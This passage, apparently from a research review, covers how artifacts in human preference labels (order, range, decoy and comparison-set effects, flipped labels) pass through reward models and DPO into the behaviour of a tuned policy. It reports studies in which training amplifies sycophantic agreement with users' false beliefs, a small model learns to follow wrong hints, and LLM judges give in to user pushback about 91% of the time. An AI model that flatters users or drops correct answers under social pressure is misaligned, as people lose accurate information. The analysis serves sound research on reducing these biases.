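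Rath and Marupudi, in *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, attribute the difference to how hard the comparisons are. On their account, the effect appears when people can easily see that the target beats the decoy but struggle to compare the decoy with the competitor. They asked 30 people to pick the best value among metal discs of different sizes, each printed with a price. The target and competitor were equally good value, but when people picked one of those two, they picked the target 59% of the time. In another experiment, which used only numbers, they made the effect appear and disappear by changing how hard the comparisons were.

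These accounts lead to different predictions about chatbot responses. Rath and Marupudi would expect the comparison to favour attraction, because accuracy is hard to trade against tone. Brendl and colleagues would expect no attraction or even repulsion, because tone is a quality rather than a quantity. The prediction is clearer for images that differ only in size and resolution, because Brendl and colleagues found strong attraction with photo prints that varied only in those ways.

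Evidence from real purchases is mixed. In *Decoy Effects in a Massive Real-World Shopping Dataset*, Devine (2023) found that British shoppers tended to favour wines that were better than the alternatives in the way a target is better than a decoy. In *No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options*, Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) found no such effect in a large experiment on a flight-booking site. A developer should therefore test for decoys without assuming which response they will help.

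### Votes between related chatbots

In the largest study of AI votes, Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. We can use these votes to test whether one score per model is enough to predict all the results, but not how adding a third answer affects the choice, because Arena voters see only two.

Bakshi and colleagues expected the better of two versions of the same model to beat the other more often than their results against other models imply. The two versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a comparison between them rests on the few details that differ. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%.

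To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = k × (score of A − score of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A value of 1.37 means votes are as lopsided as the plain model would predict for a score gap 37% larger. This raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

Thurstone's formula gives a reason to expect values of k above 1. If two responses make correlated impressions, the random differences between them are smaller, so the better response wins more votes for the same gap in quality. If the impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions.

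Bakshi and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require fitting scores. For each pair of models, A and B, they found the opponents that both had faced. If A beats an opponent by 0.8 in log-odds and B beats the same opponent by 0.4, the implied gap between A and B is 0.4. They averaged the implied gaps over the shared opponents and compared the average with the gap in direct votes between A and B. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the slope of the direct gaps against the implied gaps should be 1.

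| Relationship between the two models | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | Slope from shared opponents | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.28 | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Different generations from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.10 | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |
| Unrelated | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 | 1 (by definition) |

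The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The 2025 data show effects in the same direction but contain only a thirteenth as many votes, so they barely rule out a multiplier of 1 for any single relationship. With a lower threshold for including pairs, the three multipliers together differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004).

The size of the effect depends on how the analyst treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The multipliers in the table exclude ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, reduces the 2023–24 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Timing doesn't explain the effect, because unrelated models that entered Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

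### Similar wording and different tastes

If shared details cause the effect, it should be stronger when two language models write alike. Bakshi and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in wording, formatting and meaning. In the 2025 data, the multiplier grew by 12% for each standard deviation increase in similarity of wording. Once the statistical model included this similarity, knowing that two language models were related added almost nothing.

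The result was less clear in an overlapping set of 2024 votes, where formatting predicted the effect better than wording did and family relationships still added information. Meaning was the weakest of the three measures in both data sets. These are correlations, and related models share much besides their wording.

Differences among voters could produce the same pattern without any context effect. Suppose every voter gives model A a lead of 1 in log-odds over its sibling B. Both models have a chatty style, which half the voters like and half dislike. The style adds 2 to either sibling's log-odds against an outsider, C, among voters who like it and subtracts 2 among those who dislike it. If C is otherwise as good as B, B wins 50% of its votes against C. A wins 61%, the average of 95% among voters who like the style and 27% among those who dislike it.

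These results imply a gap of only 0.45 between A and B. But the shared style cancels out when voters compare them directly, so those votes show the full gap of 1. The multiplier is therefore 2.2, even though every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether the effect comes from differences in taste between annotators or from similarity affecting each comparison. A developer with annotator records can at least fit separate scores for groups with different tastes. If the multiplier falls towards 1 within those groups, differences in taste explain some of the effect.

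Varied prompts can have the same effect as varied voters, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. The multipliers remained when each model was given a separate score for each of 20 topics, although differences between prompts within a topic could still contribute to them.

Whether any of this applies to reward models is an open question. An Arena score describes a model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. But many training pairs are two samples from the same policy, which are often near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that labels on such pairs are also more decisive, in which case DPO with a single β would misestimate the gaps.

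Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the other options change the choice in 177,467 human comparisons of text summaries. Pairs from the same policy had a multiplier of 1.17 overall, but only 1.02 in the part of the data intended for training. Summaries with more similar meanings had lower multipliers, the opposite of the Arena result. The researchers consider the test inconclusive.

### A correction with four to six parameters

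The correction keeps one score per model but adds two adjustments for each kind of relationship, one for decisiveness and one for the tendency to tie. Three kinds of relationship therefore add six parameters. Another version replaces the kinds of relationship with similarity of wording and difference in length, which adds four parameters, or six if formatting is included.

On held-out votes from 2023–24, plain Bradley-Terry scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The decisiveness multipliers reduced this error to about 4%, but most of the improvement in predicting votes came from the tie adjustments. The leaderboard hardly changed, because 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

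A multiplier fitted to one set of models may not suit another. When Bakshi and colleagues froze the family multipliers and applied them to newer models, the predicted odds became too lopsided. The researchers could not show that the correction improved predictions of which model would win.

A lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by comparing them directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 decided votes between the two gave a win rate accurate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the lab collected, unless the lab corrected for the multiplier.

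### Adding a third answer

To test independence, Bakshi and colleagues used four inexpensive language models as judges rather than people, including GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. For each of 200 prompts, the judges saw three answers at once and picked the best. Some sets contained answers from a model, its sibling and an unrelated model. In others, an answer from a second unrelated model, about as strong as the sibling, replaced the sibling's.

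If independence holds, this replacement shouldn't change the odds between the two answers that remain. But if siblings split votes, as the red and blue bus split riders, an answer should do worse against the outsider when its sibling is present. Answers did do worse, by 0.10 in log-odds on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), compared with the 0.69 expected if siblings were perfect substitutes.

When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 and the interval included zero (−0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Part of the original shift may therefore come from pooling prompts. If two siblings are both good at code and poor at poetry, they tend to win on the same prompts and take wins from each other, even when every choice satisfies independence.

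The closest human evidence comes from PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice and found a clear red-bus shift only between Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 (0.40, interval 0.08 to 0.69). The estimates were close to zero for different sizes of model and for other models from the same lab.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

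The third option matters most in practice when annotators rank several responses and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. If the annotator's impression of each response doesn't depend on the others, and the annotator ranks the responses by those impressions, then P ranks above Q exactly as often as it would win if the two appeared alone, so splitting is harmless on average.

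Under this condition, even near-copies do not distort a full ranking. Suppose half the annotators prefer Q to both P and a reworded copy of P, and the other half prefer both versions of P to Q. P ranks above Q half the time, so the fitted gap between P and Q is correctly zero.

The result changes if the developer records only the winner and counts it as beating every other response. Q wins half the sets, and P and its copy win a quarter each. The sets that the copy wins provide no label for P against Q, so Q beats P in two-thirds of the remaining labels. The fitted gap is 0.69 in Q's favour, although annotators like P and Q equally. Developers who ask only for the best of several responses are therefore more exposed to the red-bus problem than those who collect full rankings.

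Full rankings don't protect against attraction, repulsion or compromise effects, because the third response changes how annotators judge P or Q. That change remains in the labels after the ranking is split into pairs, and developers can't detect it from the pairs unless they record which other responses were on the screen.

Labels from the same ranking aren't independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the label for A over C follows automatically. The 36 labels from a ranking of nine responses contain at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent labels could contain. One misjudgment can also make several labels wrong. If an annotator ranks the fifth-best response first, for example, four labels are wrong. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole rankings, and preferably whole annotators.

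Ouyang and colleagues encountered this dependence when training their reward model. When they shuffled the pairs from all rankings together, the model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each ranking in the same training batch.

To test this directly, the developer can randomly assign annotators to rank P and Q alongside one of two third responses. One could be a flawed version of P, and the other an equally weak response that resembles neither P nor Q. Both groups rank the same number of responses, so a difference in effort can't explain the result. The developer then compares how often P ranks above Q in each group. The developer can also compare first choices, because a red-bus effect can appear in them but not in the full ranking.

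If P and Q are evenly matched, 1,000 rankings in each group give a margin of error of about 0.18, the same as in the range test. That is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the original decoy experiment. Reducing the margin to 0.10, the size of the shift among the language-model judges, takes about 3,100 rankings in each group.

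## Calculating how much of a label artifact reaches the model

An order effect of 0.13 in log-odds can almost vanish in training, or it can nearly quadruple the odds that the tuned policy writes in a particular style. Which happens depends on whether the effect coincides with a feature of the responses' text, and on β, the constant that controls how close the policy stays to its starting point.

### What each kind of model can see

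Standard reward models and DPO score each response without information about its position, so neither can learn to favour the response on the left.

An order effect can still reach these models in two ways. If responses are assigned to slots at random, it adds noise to the labels. If one kind of response appears in the favoured slot more often than the others, the labels make that kind look better than it is, and the model learns to score it higher.

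A judge model that reads both responses together can learn to favour a position, because its input includes the order of the responses. Some of these judges have much larger order effects than people do. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8% on one benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6% in another, an order effect of at least 1.0 in log-odds. Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the researchers' own fine-tuned judge leaned towards the second. That lean shrank towards a 50% split during reinforcement learning.

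Human labels may have nothing to do with these habits. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) attributes them to the judge's initial pretrained weights. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their judges on synthetic pairs, without human labels, and still had to guard against verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. They put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and tested a reward given only when the judge was right in both. They also trained a judge that scores one response at a time, so order cannot affect its verdicts.

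One advantage of reading both responses is that a judge can learn the order effect g separately from the quality gap, provided the responses were assigned to slots at random. Averaging the judge's log-odds over the two orders then gives the gap without the order effect. A model that can't see the slot has to fit a blend of the gap and the order effect.

### Random slots shrink the gap

Suppose response A is truly ahead of B by 1 in log-odds, and appearing first adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds. Annotators then choose A 82% of the time when it comes first (σ(1.5)) and 62% when it comes second (σ(0.5)). If the order is random, they choose A 72% of the time on average, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94 in log-odds. Without the order effect, they would choose A 73% of the time, and the gap would be 1.

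For a true gap d and an order effect g, the exact result is

fitted gap = d + log[ (eᵈ + cosh g) / (1 + eᵈ cosh g) ]

where cosh g is the average of eᵍ and e⁻ᵍ. When d is positive, the logarithm is negative but never large enough to cancel d. The fitted gap therefore shrinks and never changes sign, so the better response stays ahead however strong the order effect is.

The loss is usually too small to matter. When g is 0.131, roughly the lean towards the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference, a gap of 1 becomes 0.996. Even when g is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.94, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising β from 0.1 to 0.106.

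A few annotators who ignore the responses shrink the measured gap more than a small push shared by every annotator. If one in ten always clicks the first slot, a true gap of 3 becomes 2.28, because these annotators choose the worse response half the time no matter how bad it is. If every annotator instead had a push of 0.2, which favors the first slot by the same amount on evenly matched pairs, the gap would be 2.98.

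Assigning slots at random also leaves a small imbalance by chance. Over n comparisons between two styles, this typically causes an error of about g/√n, where g is the order effect. For an order effect of 0.5 and 10,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.005.

### One source in the favoured slot

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's response second, and that the whole 0.131 is an order effect. The log-odds in favour of the new model's response are then d + 0.131 for every pair, so it wins 53.3% of the time when the two responses are equally good. The reward model gives an extra 0.131 to whatever distinguishes the new model's writing, such as headings or a cheerful opening.

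If the new model appears in the favoured slot in a share q of comparisons, its advantage is roughly (2q − 1) × g, where g is the order effect. With a 60–40 split, the advantage would be about a fifth of g, or 0.026. The same calculation applies to carry-over when all annotators share a queue, with the effect of the preceding pair in place of g.

The next step is to turn a reward advantage into a change in behaviour. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt,

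average of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where y is a response written by π, r(y) is its reward and π₀ is the reference policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same.

Consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

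β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero. The ideal policy is therefore π* itself. In the odds between two responses, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

An artifact that adds Δ to the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds by e^(Δ/β). If every response in a style gets the same extra Δ, the odds of that style change by the same factor. For the slot example at β = 0.1, the factor is e^1.31, or about 3.7.

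| β | Factor for an advantage of 0.131 | Style that would have been 50% of output | Style that would have been 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 93% | 60% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the 53% preference in the labels, and any smaller β amplifies it. By the same formula, the hypothetical shift of 0.12 that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate for strained annotators would become a factor of 3.3 at β = 0.1.

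### When the factor is an upper bound

The factor of 3.7 is the most this mechanism can do under the following conditions:

- The order effect is no larger than 0.131, which HelpSteer2-Preference can't confirm without swapped pairs.
- The reward model fits the share of annotators who chose each response, rather than memorising single labels. With one label per pair, memorising pushes the fitted gap towards infinity.
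- The developer doesn't stretch the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.
- Training goes no further than the ideal policy for that β.

Several things would make the real factor smaller. The new model may not always fill the favoured slot. The reward model may not detect the new model's style, or other labels may come from comparisons with the same style in the other slot. Training may also stop well short of the ideal policy.

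The same bound applies to DPO if the models are flexible enough. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that reinforcement learning and DPO reach equally good policies with unlimited data, provided the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the ideal one. Reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited, and DPO does at least as well as reinforcement learning if only the reward model is. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. A small reward model might miss some of an artifact, but it would probably also miss some of what annotators really value.

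With limited data, the two methods may also differ in how many labels they need to learn an artifact. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only a few of many features, and show that a suitably designed reward model needs far fewer labels than DPO to identify those features. A source's style could be one such feature, so a reward model might also learn a slot artifact from fewer labels. This is an inference, because their task contains no artifact.

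### Range effects change the weights

Being unable to see the slot gives no protection against range effects, because accuracy and style are in the text. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, u × accuracy + v × style, and a batch with a narrow range of accuracy changes the weights by m and n. The reward gap between two responses then changes by

Δ = m × (difference in accuracy) + n × (difference in style)

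and the ideal policy's odds change by e^(Δ/β), as before.

In the range example, P is 10 points ahead of Q on accuracy and 20 points behind on style. If the log-odds of choosing P are five times the difference in total range value, each point of either quality adds 0.05 to the log-odds in the wide batch, and P trails by 0.5. In the batch where accuracy runs only from 50 to 75, each point of accuracy adds 0.2, and P leads by 1. This shift of 1.5 multiplies the model's odds of P over Q by 4.5 at β = 1 and by more than 3 million at β = 0.1.

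The basic range formula probably overstates the shift. But even the shift of 0.56 that Bondi and colleagues measured between their two sets of complex work contracts would change the odds by a factor of 270 at β = 0.1. In that experiment the attribute with the wider range gained weight, so the odds would move towards Q instead of P. Range effects could therefore matter much more than order effects.

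These factors compare the policies trained on the two batches. They don't measure how far either one is from a correct policy. A developer can aim for an order effect of zero, but there is no neutral range of accuracy to aim for.

If both weights grow in proportion, the policy moves further, as it would with a smaller β. Pooling equal numbers of labels from a batch with a gap of 1 and a batch with a gap of 2 gives a fitted gap of 1.42, slightly below the midpoint for the same reason that random slots shrink a gap. This holds only if the reward model can't distinguish the batches. If one batch is medical questions and the other is poetry, the model can learn separate weights for each.

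### Features that grow without being rewarded

A source's style consists of many features, and training on an artifact can increase all of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule for which features grow. They define β as the inverse of the penalty weight. With β as the penalty weight itself, the rule for a feature f is

change in the average of f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

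The covariance, Cov(f, r), is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to get higher rewards. It covers the responses that the starting policy writes, before any tuning. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the rule becomes

change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it) / β

where p is how often the starting policy produces the feature. If it almost never does, or almost always does, training has little to select from.

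This first-order rule is accurate when training changes the policy only slightly. For a style that starts at 50% and has an advantage of 0.131, it gives 53% at β = 1, which matches the exact formula. At β = 0.1, it gives 83%, while the exact formula gives 79%. For a style that starts at 10%, with the same advantage and β = 0.1, the rule gives 22% and the exact formula gives 29%.

The covariance between a feature and reward doesn't depend on why they occur together. Suppose half the starting policy's answers are in the favoured style, and 60% of those contain bullet lists, compared with 40% of the rest. Even if annotators don't care about lists, the rule predicts that the share of answers with lists will rise from 50% to about 57% at β = 0.1. The exact figure is 56%. An audit that looks only for the features annotators say they like would miss this increase.

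*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this process hitchhiking and derives a version for a single training step. For any trait that can be read from the text, the change in its average equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

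The test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The covariance estimates closely tracked the change.

The equation is true by definition when the probabilities are exact, so the experiment mainly shows that a few samples are enough to estimate it. The equation also uses probabilities from after the training step, so it explains a change that has already happened. Shapira and colleagues' rule uses only the reward model and the starting policy, so a developer can apply it before training.

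### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Shapira and colleagues study the case where a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it. To find out whether preference labels will encourage this, they consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. They compute the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response in each pair, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses. When it is positive, training therefore increases sycophancy, at least while the policy stays close to its starting point.

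They then measured the difference in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question containing a user's mistake, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to agree with the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions.

These differences predicted how sycophancy changed under best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less common on the others. However, the two instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for this. The experiment also doesn't show that annotators caused the differences.

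Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this. If it is true, votes from chatbot users would encourage sycophancy more than labels from independent annotators.

The average reward can wrongly predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so the first-order rule predicts less sycophancy. Training instead mostly drops the tenth answer and promotes the other nine, so if agreement starts at 50%, it rises to 57% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 0.1. The first-order prediction is right only when β is above about 10, far higher than in the examples so far.

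A safer check is to average e^(r/β) instead of r, with M₁ as the average over the starting policy's responses that have the feature and M₀ as the average over those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that the ideal policy produces the feature more often than the starting policy exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

### The smallest correction to the reward

The same two averages give a correction. Subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that has the feature, where

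λ = β log(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the example above, λ is 0.30 at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this keeps the feature exactly as common as it was before training. Among all policies in which the feature hasn't grown, the result is the closest to the uncorrected policy in KL divergence.

The penalty differs from prompt to prompt, and calculating it takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts where the user is mistaken. Both versions need a reliable detector for the feature, but agreement can be implicit, and a policy under training may learn wordings that the detector misses. They didn't test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

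For slot artifacts, the correction can remove real improvements along with the artifact. If a source's style gains 0.131 from its slot and is otherwise no better or worse, λ is 0.131. If every response in that style is also better by 0.3, λ is 0.431, and the correction removes all of it. Preventing any growth makes sense for agreement with false beliefs, which is undesirable in itself, but for a slot artifact a developer should subtract only the part due to the slot, which is 0.131 in this example.

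### Training on a choice among several responses

When no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the labels, the labels and the mean reward can favour different behaviours. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show how the independence of irrelevant alternatives can cause a worse failure, in which training favours responses that most people don't prefer. They consider people choosing the best of several responses. The usual loss assumes that the chance of choosing A is e^r(A) divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses shown. For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

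Suppose 60% of people want informative answers and 40% want concise ones, and neither group cares which answer of the right kind it gets. If they choose among two informative answers and one concise answer, each informative answer gets 30% of the choices and the concise one gets 40%. The loss therefore gives the concise answer a higher reward than each informative one, by log(4/3), or 0.29. At β = 0.1, this raises the ideal policy's odds of writing the concise answer rather than a given informative one by a factor of 18. With only one answer of each kind, the informative answer would have the higher reward, by 0.41.

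This is the red bus and blue bus problem again, and a good starting policy makes it worse. Under this loss, a kind of response earns the higher reward only if people choose it more often than its average share of the screens that show both kinds. Suppose the policy already writes informative answers 80% of the time. The share of people who must prefer them then rises with the number of responses on the screen:

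| Responses on screen | Share of people who must prefer informative answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

The threshold is a simple majority for pairs, but with four responses even a 60% majority isn't enough. Xu and colleagues prove that below the threshold, both DPO and a reward model followed by policy optimization produce policies that, as the data grow, generate only the less popular kind of response. This extreme result depends partly on their training setup, in which the penalty for drifting from the reference policy fades as the number of labels rises. If the penalty's weight β were fixed, the policy would still move in the wrong direction, but only by the factor e^(Δ/β).

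They also trained a reward model on answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. When trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it predicted fewer than half correctly and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

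The simulated annotators treated GPT-4's answers as near-perfect substitutes for one another. Real responses may be less similar. In Bakshi and colleagues' test, answers from sibling models took far fewer votes from each other than perfect substitutes would.

### Why pairs are safer

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise choices. As with the reworded copy of P, this works if annotators rank all the answers but not if they pick only a winner. In the example with three answers, fitting to the winners alone would still give a gap of 0.29 in the wrong direction.

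Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), can fail even on real pairs. They score a response by the policy's probability of writing it, without dividing by the reference policy's probability as DPO does. The score then depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of response to another, and there are 10 possible responses of the preferred kind and 100 of the other. To match the labels, inclusive learning makes each preferred response 1.5 times as likely as each of the others. If the penalty for drifting is negligible, the preferred responses together get 15 parts out of 115, or 13% of the output. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, because a long answer has more possible wordings. In DPO, the number of wordings affects the policy and the reference alike, so it cancels out.

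Pairs are safe in Xu and colleagues' analysis partly because it assumes only two kinds of response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But when all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by total wins. Red has 7 wins to blue's 6, because everyone prefers red to green. The fitted reward puts red about 0.3 above blue, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the ideal policy's odds of red over blue by about 20.

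All five people are consistent, and no context effect has changed anyone's choice. If the developer had compared only red and blue, blue would have won. The pool a developer draws pairs from can therefore determine which response the policy learns to favour, even when every label is accurate.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the policy towards a maximal lottery, a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. In the colour example, this lottery always chooses blue. Adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the balance between the other options. But to find a maximal lottery, a developer has to predict the vote between any two responses instead of giving each a score. A model that makes these predictions by reading both responses can learn a bias towards one slot.

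## What training experiments show about biased labels

Several research groups have tested parts of the path from label artifacts to model behaviour by flipping labels at random, introducing a preference for bullet lists, or tracing a preference for attractive faces from human rankings to generated images. No published experiment appears to follow a measured human order, range or comparison-set effect all the way to the behaviour of a tuned policy.

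### Secretly swapped choices

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between two faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. Many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses, shown side by side. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why in writing. Four of these ten times, it was the response they had rejected.

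Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four. For 42 of the 182 unreported swaps, the written reason described the response that Wu had swapped in, as if the person had chosen it. In another 69 cases the reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so some participants seem to have remembered their choice without reporting the swap. The other 71 reasons were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it").

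This fits Slovic's view that people often construct preferences on the spot, but it doesn't measure errors in labels, because the software had recorded each choice before the swap and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses. Missing a swap also differs from an order or range effect. A person could prefer the same response in both orders and still not notice the wrong text on the next page.

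The participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is more direct evidence of noisy labels, although it reflects differences between people as well as changes of mind.

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges by falsely telling them that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models could check this against their first answer, which was still in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false statement. Social pressure had a much larger effect, with the typical model giving in 91% of the time when the user disagreed and asked it to reconsider.

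### Training on flipped labels

Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 human comparisons from a public Anthropic data set, after flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Wu measured the reward margin, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in a separate test set. By Wu's estimate, the margin halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

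Flipping a small proportion of labels hardly changed accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and it reached chance only at 50%.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Flipping a share s of labels at random has the same effect as lowering attention to 1 − 2s in Cai and Li's model. An attention of 0.5, which roughly halved the goldfish gap, therefore corresponds to flipping a quarter of the labels. In theory, flipping about 24% of labels halves a gap of 1, and this figure lies between Wu's two estimates. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, and the better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

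A developer could undo uniform shrinkage by lowering β, so a halved margin doesn't mean half the information is gone. But random flips also make the scores noisier, and no choice of β can fix that. With 30% of labels flipped, the small model ranked 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels.

To test whether flipped labels affect which responses a reward model selects, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the one it scored highest. The model trained on the original labels then scored all the selections. Its own selections scored 0.335 higher than random answers. For the models trained on flipped labels, this gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and was about zero at 50%.

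The zero at 50% was inevitable, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. Every corrupted model also gave its picks higher scores as it chose from more answers, which is more worrying. The highest of 64 scores will be high even if the scores are meaningless, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the answers were improving. Wu tested only selection among answers and did not tune a policy with reinforcement learning or DPO.

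The small model trained with 50% of its labels flipped still tended to rank responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Those labels favoured neither long nor short responses, so a reward model can have a length bias that did not come from its labels.

### Flips on close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, and the small model then disagreed with the uncorrupted model on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, and the small model's disagreement was 23%.

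This result may not apply to order effects. Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, whereas an order effect reverses only some of them, and does so in both directions when the order is randomized. The result would be concerning if it did apply, because order effects work by breaking ties and so mostly affect close pairs.

The result is also hard to square with the training loss. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. This is true of correct labels, because a label's pull on the score gap is 1 − σ(gap), which is small once the model is confident. A flipped label, however, pulls in the wrong direction with strength σ(gap), which is largest for clear pairs:

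| Score gap | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 in the right direction | 0.55 in the wrong direction | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 in the right direction | 0.95 in the wrong direction | 1 |

Flipping a label therefore changes the pull by the same amount on any pair. Clear pairs tend to differ more in whatever the model scores, so flipping their labels should do more harm than flipping those of close pairs. Something else about the close pairs must have mattered, and the finding needs replication before developers use it to decide which labels to check.

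### Planting a preference for lists

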